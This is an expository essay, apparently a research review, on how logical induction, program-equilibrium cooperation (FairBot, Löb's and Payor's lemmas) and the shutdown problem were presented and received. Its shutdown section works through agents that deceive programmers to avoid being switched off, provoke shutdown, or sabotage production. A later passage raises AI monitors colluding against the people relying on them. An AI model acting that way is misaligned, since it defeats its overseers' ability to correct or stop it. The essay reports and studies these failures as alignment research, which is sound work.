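The algorithm now needs prices at which the super-trader cannot profit. Consider an adjustment that can be applied to any prices for the finitely many sentences the super-trader might trade that day. It raises each price by the number of shares the super-trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the super-trader would sell, and cuts off the results at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was, so this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the super-trader would still buy a sentence at those prices,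 the sentence's price must already be $1. If it would still sell one, the price must be $0. The super-trader cannot profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0.

The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to the fixed point that the super-trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore never exceed a dollar, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

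The argument fails if traders can react abruptly. Suppose a sentence says that its own price today is below $0.50. A trader who buys it below $0.50 and sells it at $0.50 or above makes money at every price. "Logical Induction" therefore requires the amount each trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. The market's prices for sentences like this approach $0.50.

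### Two versions for two kinds of reader

The idea and its main proof fit in a page or two, but the preprint is more than 125 pages long. Twelve groups of consequences of the criterion and seven appendices account for much of the extra length. The preprint also discusses 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a theory, including five that its algorithm lacks or may lack.

The notation is heavy too. Functions that give each sentence a number from 0 to 1 are called "valuations", "pricings" or "belief states", depending on whether they are computable and how many sentences they cover. The price of φ on day n is written Pₙ(φ) when it is a belief and φ*ⁿ when it is an input to a trader's rule. Readers also meet "expressible features", "EF-progressions" and "LUVs" (logically uncertain variables). "Logical Induction" acknowledges that its use of "world" is nonstandard, since logicians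 usually reserve the word for consistent labellings, and invites readers to skim or skip the notation section. But some of the notation is necessary, because without an exact language for trading rules, nobody could verify that a particular trader runs in polynomial time and responds continuously.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a version about a ninth as long. It appeared at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge that draws philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists, and its title uses the philosophers' name for the problem. The paper reaches the criterion in five definitions, describes exploitation in a sentence, and lists only twelve properties of logical inductors. It leaves out the algorithm and all the full proofs.

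A philosopher can learn from the conference version what logical induction is and why it might matter, but someone who wants to check the main theorem or adapt the algorithm still has to read the preprint. MIRI saw the need for a shorter text from the start, and its announcement, *New paper* (2016), suggested that readers begin with an abridged version.

### What readers found

A week after the paper's release, Yuan (2016) introduced it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the n-Category Café, a group blog about category theory and related mathematics. He summed up the criterion in one sentence about a bookmaker with limited computing power. When a reader complained that he had left out how the algorithm works, another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, explained it the same day in three short paragraphs covering the super-trader, the need for continuity and the use of Brouwer's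 theorem. His only real simplification was to say that the super-trader makes no bets at the chosen prices, when it may still make bets that cannot win.

So at least one reader could extract the core of the proof within eight days, despite the paper's length and notation. In *Logical Induction*, a post on a stock-market investor's blog, Peter (2016) welcomed the use of prediction markets but found the paper somewhat hard for non-mathematicians and recommended a video.

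The mathematicians' main objection was about relevance. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, wanted to know what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. He thought it was largely analogies between fields, and saw little about them in the paper. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author, replied that the prices do reflect some analogies. If a fast program can list two series of hard statements that are usually true or false together, the prices in one series will come to track those in the other. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, found this interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies come as two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. The exchange was about what the theorem covers, and none of them had trouble with the notation.

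People close to MIRI soon began to vary the definitions. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed four follow-up posts on a forum for agent foundations, including "Universal Inductors" and "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex".

The preprint contains some slips that a careful reader can repair. In the proof that covers the digits of π, the authors show that a trader's purchases add up to infinity, then write that the sum "must instead be bounded" when they mean "unbounded". In the proof that the limiting prices are consistent, one line has "not both φ and ψ" where it should have "φ or ψ". Neither slip affects a theorem.

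A proof assistant would catch mistakes of that kind, but not a stranger problem that readers later noticed in the definition. Suppose someone posted a logical inductor's limiting probabilities as fixed prices from the first day. These should be better than any of the prices that lead up to them, yet a trader can exploit them. Every provable sentence would cost exactly $1 even before its proof appeared. A trader could sell one such sentence each day without risk, because the dollar it receives covers the most it could owe. But the definition also counts worlds that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, including some in which all the unproved sentences are false and the trader keeps the money from them. If the proofs arrive slowly enough, the trader's value in those worlds grows without limit. Theorists have since considered a weaker criterion that the limiting prices would satisfy. The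 problem does not affect the proofs in the preprint, but finding it required someone to think about what the definition was for.

### An older theorem about forecasters

Earlier work had already used the fixed-point step. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had developed game-theoretic probability, which replaces the usual axioms of probability with a betting game. In each round, Forecaster announces a probability, Skeptic bets at the odds it implies, and Reality reveals the outcome. A law of probability then becomes a claim that Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes him very rich if the law fails, as *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* outlines.

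*Defensive forecasting*, from 2005, uses the same game to make forecasts. If Skeptic's bet depends continuously on the probability, Forecaster can always pick a probability that stops Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever Reality does. The proof for a single yes-or-no event takes a few lines. Skeptic buys S(p) shares at price p, where a negative number means he sells. If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise S never changes sign, because it is continuous. Forecaster then announces 1 if Skeptic always buys and 0 if he always sells, and Skeptic cannot gain.

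*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to many quantities at once. If f is the list of forecasts and y the list of outcomes, Skeptic's capital changes by

⟨S(f), y − f⟩,

which means that one multiplies each bet by the difference between outcome and forecast and adds up the results. Forecaster can always choose f so that this sum is zero or negative for every possible y. Now let f be the prices of finitely many sentences and y their truth values. The theorem becomes exactly the lemma that Garrabrant and colleagues proved with Brouwer's theorem eleven years later.

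*Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with an earlier version of the idea, from 2004, and relates it to Leonid Levin's lemma about forecasts that pass a given test of randomness. The role of continuity was also already known. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that Forecaster can still succeed by randomising the forecast when Skeptic's bets are discontinuous, and that one can derive this from the continuous case by smoothing the bets.

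The rest of logical induction goes well beyond these results. In the forecasting game, Reality settles each bet at the end of the round. A bet on a mathematical sentence may take a million days to settle, or may never settle, and traders can resell their shares in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to value holdings across every world not yet ruled out and enforce budgets as the list of theorems grew. They also derived results about logic, for example that the limiting prices are consistent and that the market's prices for sentences about its own prices become accurate.

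Neither version of the paper cites defensive forecasting, Shafer or Vovk, although the preprint has a long section on related work in philosophy, logic and AI. The preprint's closest model for the market is a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used prediction markets to design a learning algorithm. A reader of a later summary asked for defensive forecasting to be credited as a precursor. MIRI had made a similar omission in its earlier paper on delayed feedback, where an outside reviewer had to point out existing work. The literatures on mathematical uncertainty and online forecasting use different words for nearly the same things, so someone searching the first would have little reason to look in the second.

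Proving the lemma again took only about a page. The missing citation may have done more harm by keeping readers away. Specialists in game-theoretic probability already understood the preprint's seemingly most surprising step and were well placed to check the rest, but nothing in its references would have led them to it.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) addressed the problem of choosing actions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also presented at TARK. Demski was at MIRI and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon, so the approach had reached a university computer science department.

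*Logical Induction* includes an example of how knowing every logical truth can prevent an agent from choosing the better option. The agent may take option A, which pays 0.5, or option B, which pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew every logical truth, it would know which option it was going to choose. If that was A, B would pay more, and if it was B, A would pay more.

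Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. They impose two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If it promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

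Suppose the agent can repeatedly either take a sure payment x or bet that a distant binary digit of π is 1, which pays 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always right, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" earns more than 0.49 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for any number below 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must then earn about the larger of x and 0.5, which it can do only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking x when it is above. In the paradoxical problem, the hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" is always right, so the agent learns to take A almost every time.

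When two such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, they can settle into any coordinated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. This makes the theory useful for studying cooperation.

This is uptake, though not the kind in which a new theorem uses an old one as a lemma. Like the logical induction paper, Oesterheld and colleagues consider only hypotheses that a fast program can compute, and they keep the general idea that an agent should withstand competition from every such hypothesis indefinitely. But their definition has no market or traders, and a reader can follow it without learning the preprint's notation.

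The theory is less useful to experimental researchers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that it gives no upper limits on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no usable estimates of how much computing a given task requires. Rewriting the preprint in friendlier notation would not fill these gaps. A theory that did fill them could save machine-learning researchers from running experiments whose results it predicted.

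## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code: one idea found several times

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

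The outcome can change if the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before choosing. Economists, computer scientists and alignment theorists have all worked out ways for such programs to cooperate in a single game. We can examine their work to see whether people rediscovered the idea because the earlier versions were hard to read.

### A program that recognises itself

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To make the comparison, it can rebuild its own code from a template of itself, a technique called quining. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the remaining copy would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0.

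At least three people published this program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ken Binmore had also considered players who exchange their code, but still thought cooperation was irrational. Moshe Tennenholtz presented the program in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. He showed that these equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone.

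Barasz and colleagues write that Tennenholtz "reproduced" the result, which leaves open whether he had seen the earlier papers. Some people who built on his work probably had not seen them. An early version of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program Equilibrium* credits the concept to Tennenholtz alone, while the journal version also credits Howard.

The papers were scattered across decision theory, economics and multi-agent systems research, so someone in one field could easily miss the others and find the same idea again. Poor notation is an unlikely reason for the repetition, since the program fits in one sentence.

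### FairBot

Six people developed the idea in the 2014 paper at a MIRI workshop. The paper cited earlier work by McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, whereas the logical induction papers overlooked defensive forecasting. It added a way for programs with different code to cooperate.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by the alignment researcher Andrew Critch, notes that adding a comment to one copy of the older program is enough to make the other copy defect against it. A program could instead simulate its opponent and make the same move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

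FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because they can be encoded as statements about numbers. If everything PA proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

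It is less clear what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write ⊢ a for "PA proves a", and □a for the statement, inside arithmetic, that PA proves a. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □a → a, then ⊢ a.

In other words, if PA can show that a proof of a would make a true, then PA already proves a.

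Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Then:

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The proof never assumes that the programs have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate too. They can also use different formal systems, as long as those systems share enough logic for Löb's argument.

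FairBot has the drawback of cooperating with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom to prove that FairBot would defect, because this requires showing that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA alone cannot rule out that it proves a falsehood. Two of the authors also wrote software that checked the paper's results.

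### Payor's lemma

In early 2023 Critch published another route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof needs two rules. Necessitation means that if ⊢ a, then ⊢ □a. Distributivity means that ⊢ □(a → b) → (□a → □b). The steps are:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because anything implies a true statement.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
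3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from 5 and 3.

To apply the lemma, let x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, that is, if it can prove that the group will cooperate provided there is a proof that it will. Then □(□x → x) implies that every member cooperates, which is x. That implication is the lemma's assumption, so by the lemma the whole group cooperates.

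*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) retells the argument without symbols. It calls a group trustworthy if a proof that the group will cooperate would lead it to cooperate. If members cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, then a proof that the group will cooperate is enough to make them cooperate, because it also proves that the group is trustworthy. So the group is trustworthy, its members can verify this, and they cooperate.

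The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs more. It begins by constructing a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then x", so that ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → x). It also uses a third rule, ⊢ □a → □□a, which means that PA can verify its own proofs. Given ⊢ □x → x, the proof runs as follows:

1. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □x), from the definition of ψ by necessitation and distributivity.
2. ⊢ □ψ → □x, from 1 and the third rule.
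3. ⊢ □ψ → x, from 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ ψ, from 3 and the definition of ψ.
5. ⊢ □ψ, from 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from 5 and 3.

The list is no longer than Payor's, but it doesn't show how ψ is constructed. *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, a forum post meant to explain the standard proof, skips the construction. Its author calls the construction "the most interesting part" and admits to not understanding the details well enough.

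### How much of the difficulty was presentation?

Critch described the new approach as easier to understand and estimated that its proofs were about three times shorter or simpler. But Payor's lemma is about programs with a different rule from FairBot's, so this doesn't show that the 2014 paper made FairBot's cooperation look harder than it was. For FairBots, we know only that ⊢ □x → x, which is weaker than the lemma's assumption.

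Better wording could not have removed the need for extra logic. If □a is read as "a is true", necessitation and distributivity still hold, and □a → a becomes a → a, which is provable for every a. Löb's theorem would then make every statement provable, so it cannot follow from those two rules alone. Payor's lemma still holds under this reading, because its assumption becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x.

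Löb's theorem is also needed to show that a defector cannot exploit the new program. The program cooperates after proving □x → x, which does not obviously mean that the opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, however, PA then proves x as well, so if PA is sound, both players cooperate. FairBot also cooperates exactly when PA proves that both players will. With unlimited proof search, the two rules are therefore equivalent, although showing this requires Löb's theorem. Payor made it easier to prove that the programs cooperate, but the new rule is less natural and its safety is harder to explain.

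The notation in the 2014 paper was not much of an obstacle either, because Barasz and colleagues used the standard logic of provability. Their short proof that FairBot cooperates takes two sentences for anyone who knows Löb's theorem. For everyone else, the main barrier is the theorem itself, which logicians had been explaining for decades.

Readers readily checked the lemma in Critch's post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. One commenter gave a second proof using possible worlds. Another thought academics should be able to cite the result but did not know how they would, and asked for a preprint. A follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023), describes five related designs. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* examines a possible advantage of the lemma over Löb's theorem, which is known to fail for reasoners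 who assign probabilities to statements about themselves. The lemma may still work for such reasoners.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* page lists at least six posts, including one from 2026. A major formal study of these programs, also from 2026, relies on Löb's theorem and does not cite Payor. The lemma may be less widely known because the posts about it are on the Forum, but researchers who study FairBot also have little use for a lemma about a different program.

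### Searches that have to end

FairBot's search may never end, so nobody could run the program as defined. Barasz and colleagues called their reliance on unlimited proofs a "bait-and-switch". They defended it by noting that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch worked out such a version in detail, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

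Critch's FairBot considers only proofs of up to k symbols. One might expect two of them to defect, because a proof of cooperation would apparently have to contain a proof that the other program finds a proof, and so on, until it exceeded k symbols. Write □ₖa for "a has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch showed that if a suitable system proves

□ₖa(k) → a(k) for all k above some number,

then for every large enough k, a(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The self-referential sentence does the work of the endless regress. The argument it supports is much shorter than k when k is large, partly because writing down the number k takes only about log k digits.

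Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell built on the theorem in 2022. They renamed the bounded version of FairBot "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and called the subject open-source game theory. They also introduced many other programs and listed open problems.

A program called DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", and defects if it finds one. For large enough k, it defects against every opponent, but Critch, Dennis and Russell mistakenly wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Their claim sounds right because nothing DIMCID does could make such an opponent defect. But "if I cooperate, you defect" is also true whenever DIMCID itself defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give it the proof it is looking for, and it would defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID does defect.

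*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) made this correction more than four years later. The error was in an illustration and did not affect the main theorems. The error is some evidence of thin checking, but an unusual symbol did not cause it. The illustration is in plain English and still misleads, because intuition is a poor guide to programs that reason about themselves.

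Duclaux and colleagues also solved one of the 2022 problems, for a proof system they specify in full. The question was what happens when DUPOC meets its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always choose opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

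### What the proof assistants checked

Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein proved versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The project grew partly out of another MIRI workshop, in 2015. According to Gross's *lob* repository, an early version followed "The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem", a LessWrong post, so at least one informal explanation was precise enough to guide a formal proof.

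Their paper, *Löb's Theorem* (2016), defines small formal languages inside Agda and makes progressively weaker assumptions about them:

- In the simplest, Löb's theorem is a built-in rule. Twelve lines of code show that adding the rule causes no contradiction, which is much less than proving the theorem.
- The next language has self-referential sentences built in, and about a hundred lines derive Löb's theorem from them.
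- The last constructs the self-referential sentence from simpler parts, but still assumes an operation that turns a piece of code into a quotation of itself.

The paper also defines FairBot as a program but leaves the proof that it cooperates with itself as an exercise. An appendix proves that two FairBots cooperate, but in a simpler language that takes Löb's theorem as an axiom and has no general definition of a program that plays the game. Agda therefore checked the step from Löb's theorem to cooperation, but not the theorem itself for PA, where one must build quotation and self-reference out of arithmetic. Bailitis (2024) came closer to that by proving Löb's theorem for a theory of finite sets in another proof assistant, Isabelle, using an existing formal proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

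The Agda paper has been read outside alignment research. nLab, a reference wiki for mathematicians, cites it in the opening explanation of its entry *Löb's theorem*. The paper's use of the established language of type theory probably helped it reach these readers.

Duclaux and colleagues went much further in Lean. They proved the bounded Löb theorem and the cooperation of two DUPOC programs from ordinary arithmetic. AI agents wrote most of the proof development, which is about 159,000 lines long. A reader who trusts Lean and its logic library needs to inspect only ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own bounded proofs within reasonable resource limits, a bounded form of the rule □a → □□a. Critch had assumed a stronger version of this. The size of that part suggests that the mathematics is hard even when explained clearly.

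The formalization covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and settles 69. The other nine depend on whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of length n or less, which is an open question in logic. PrudentBot avoided a similar problem by moving to a stronger system, but programs with a limited proof length cannot do this.

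Duclaux and colleagues believed that theirs was the first such treatment of programs with limited proof searches. But *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also describes itself as the first Lean formalization of the subject and covers nine programs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues do not cite it. The two projects were months apart, used the same proof assistant and drew on the same literature, so the repetition is more likely due to timing than to unreadable notation.

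### From proofs to simulations and language models

Another line of work avoids provability logic. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one simulated program cooperates outright, which takes about 1/ε steps on average. Every program earlier in the chain then copies that cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

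A programmer can understand this program without knowing any logic, and it led to further papers at mainstream AI conferences in 2023 and 2025. But it sometimes cooperates with a defector. The separate lines of research had come together by 2022, when *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* cited McAfee, Howard, Barasz and colleagues, and Critch.

Researchers have since gained a practical reason to study these games, because language models can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit programs and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs, and an appendix derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026)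 lets models that cannot read one another's code make binding commitments through a program checked in Lean.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied players with only partial knowledge of each other's code. They worry mainly that two AI systems meant to check each other might collude against the people relying on them. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a suitable partner. When the programs' information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, both players defected in every equilibrium. At 48 percent, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

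## The shutdown problem stated in two mathematical languages

The shutdown problem allows a more direct comparison of styles, because two papers on how to build an agent that does not resist being switched off use different mathematics. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines utility functions for a single agent with a shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both start from the difficulty that an agent cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

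### Two utility functions and a button

In the 2015 model the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions, which give scores to outcomes. U_N is their first attempt to describe what they want in normal operation, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

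- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, and the agent can cut the chance of a press from 50 percent to 10 percent, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, in a way that lowers the value of normal operation to 9. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 if it does nothing and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 if it deceives them. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent then gets more utility from being switched off and might do harm to provoke it. Soares and colleagues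 prove that a reward set too low or too high always has these effects when such manipulative actions are available.

Their repair is utility indifference, which goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that did not care whether the detonator went off. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

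f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if the button were not pressed, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The total expected utility of action a is then E[U_N | no press, a], whatever the chance of a press, so the agent will not give up any utility to change that chance.

But the agent now chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, and Soares and colleagues show that this breaks the design in two ways. First, an agent writing software for heavy machinery will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery respond to the button. Second, suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, "no press" implies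 heads, and the same formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

Soares and colleagues reported this as a failure and called the problem "wide-open". They suspected that the trouble with the arm came from conditioning on the absence of a press, and that it might help to reason instead about what would happen if one intervened to prevent a press.

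### A robot that asks first

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, U. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only objective is to maximise the human's utility.

Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6, and the human knows which and blocks bad actions.

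| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 3 more than the next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ and prove that with a rational human it equals

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] },

which is min{5, 3} in the example. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof is an instance of a familiar theorem in decision theory, that free information cannot lower expected utility.

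The result holds only if a press of the off switch gives the robot information about U. If a lightning strike were as likely to switch off the robot when U is +10 as when it is −6, waiting would be worth 2p, where p is the chance of being allowed to proceed, so the robot would never gain by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of 2015.

People also make mistakes. If the human chooses correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 5q − 3(1 − q), which beats acting at once only if q is above 5/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out a smoother version, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake and the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

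Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction),

where π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about U favours waiting, and a confident robot with an erratic supervisor should ignore the supervisor. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

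### What else differs between the papers

The 2015 notation is fairly ordinary, consisting of expectations, conditional probabilities and maximisation, and both papers are short. But the off-switch paper connects more clearly to what its readers already know. A game theorist will recognise the players, payoffs and prior beliefs, and the theorem can be explained in a sentence using the value of information.

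The papers also differ in ways unrelated to notation. Three of the 2015 authors worked at MIRI and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 2016 authors were at Berkeley, and one of them, Stuart Russell, had co-written a standard AI textbook. Both papers appeared at workshops of the AI conference AAAI, but the second also appeared in the main programme of IJCAI, another large AI conference, in 2017. The first paper reports a failure, while the second recommends an approach to building safer systems.

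The two papers also ask slightly different questions. Soares and colleagues want an agent that accepts correction even when its programmers have made a mistake in telling it what to value. They had already considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function and doubted that this would be enough. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would study the question, but it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2015 paper but leave the effects of a wrongly specified model to future work.

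### Holtman reworks the 2015 model

In the LessWrong post announcing his work on the problem, Koen Holtman described a doctorate in software design and a career that included experimental physics and internet standards. The work was his first paper on the safety of advanced AI, so a technically trained newcomer could evidently read the 2015 paper well enough to rework it.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests agent designs on a simulated car factory. Before the button is pressed, the agent gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Afterwards, it loses 2 for each petrol car. It can also use part of its capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later, and without a correction it lobbies for delay.

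When Holtman put a version of the 2015 correction into the simulator, he found a fault that Soares and colleagues had not mentioned. The formula uses what the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button. If the agent can predict the press with certainty, that condition has probability zero and the expectation is undefined, like a division by zero. Holtman's replacement starts from the moment of the press and computes the difference between the value of carrying on normally and the value of following the shutdown goal. With this change, the agent in the basic factory stops lobbying.

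While writing the proofs, Holtman found that he could not finish one without assuming that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent has. He then found that an agent could benefit from making this assumption false, by building a device that sabotages electric-car production when it detects the shutdown reward function. He designed a version of the agent that avoids this. He claims that his agents meet all five of the 2015 conditions, provided that the environment is not too hostile and that tampering with the button takes real resources.

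Holtman changed his notation to attract readers. The first version of the paper stayed close to the 2015 symbols. The second, from 2020, adopted conventions from Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in machine learning, but kept the same proofs. Forum readers still disagreed about how easy the paper was to follow. One spent an hour or two restating the construction in cleaner symbols and complained that Holtman used the "greater than" sign for an act of lobbying. Another thought the many time steps made the model harder to follow than the 2015 one, and spent tens of minutes tracing definitions to see one intuitive fact. A third found the proof intuitive.

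The second of these readers also proposed a test in which the agent chooses at the start between a machine that always makes petrol cars and one that switches to electric cars after the button press. After the press, Holtman's basic correction gives the agent the value that the machine's output would have under the normal goal. That value is 2 per car for the first machine and 1 for the second, so the agent picks the first, which ignores the button. This is much like the heavy-machinery failure of 2015. Holtman's full design adds a further term, and the reader was less sure that the objection applied to it.

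In later comments, Holtman wrote that he couldn't "fully fault the world" for neglecting the paper, given its dense mathematics. He was more upset that people had also somewhat neglected two follow-up papers that present the same results more accessibly. Dense mathematics therefore cannot fully explain the neglect. Doubts about whether he had solved the problem and his lack of an established audience probably mattered too. He also came to agree with the 2015 authors' suspicion that they had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual.

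### Thornley's version for decision theorists

The philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, reducing the five conditions to three. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley presented the problem as an engineering puzzle that decision theorists were equipped to work on.

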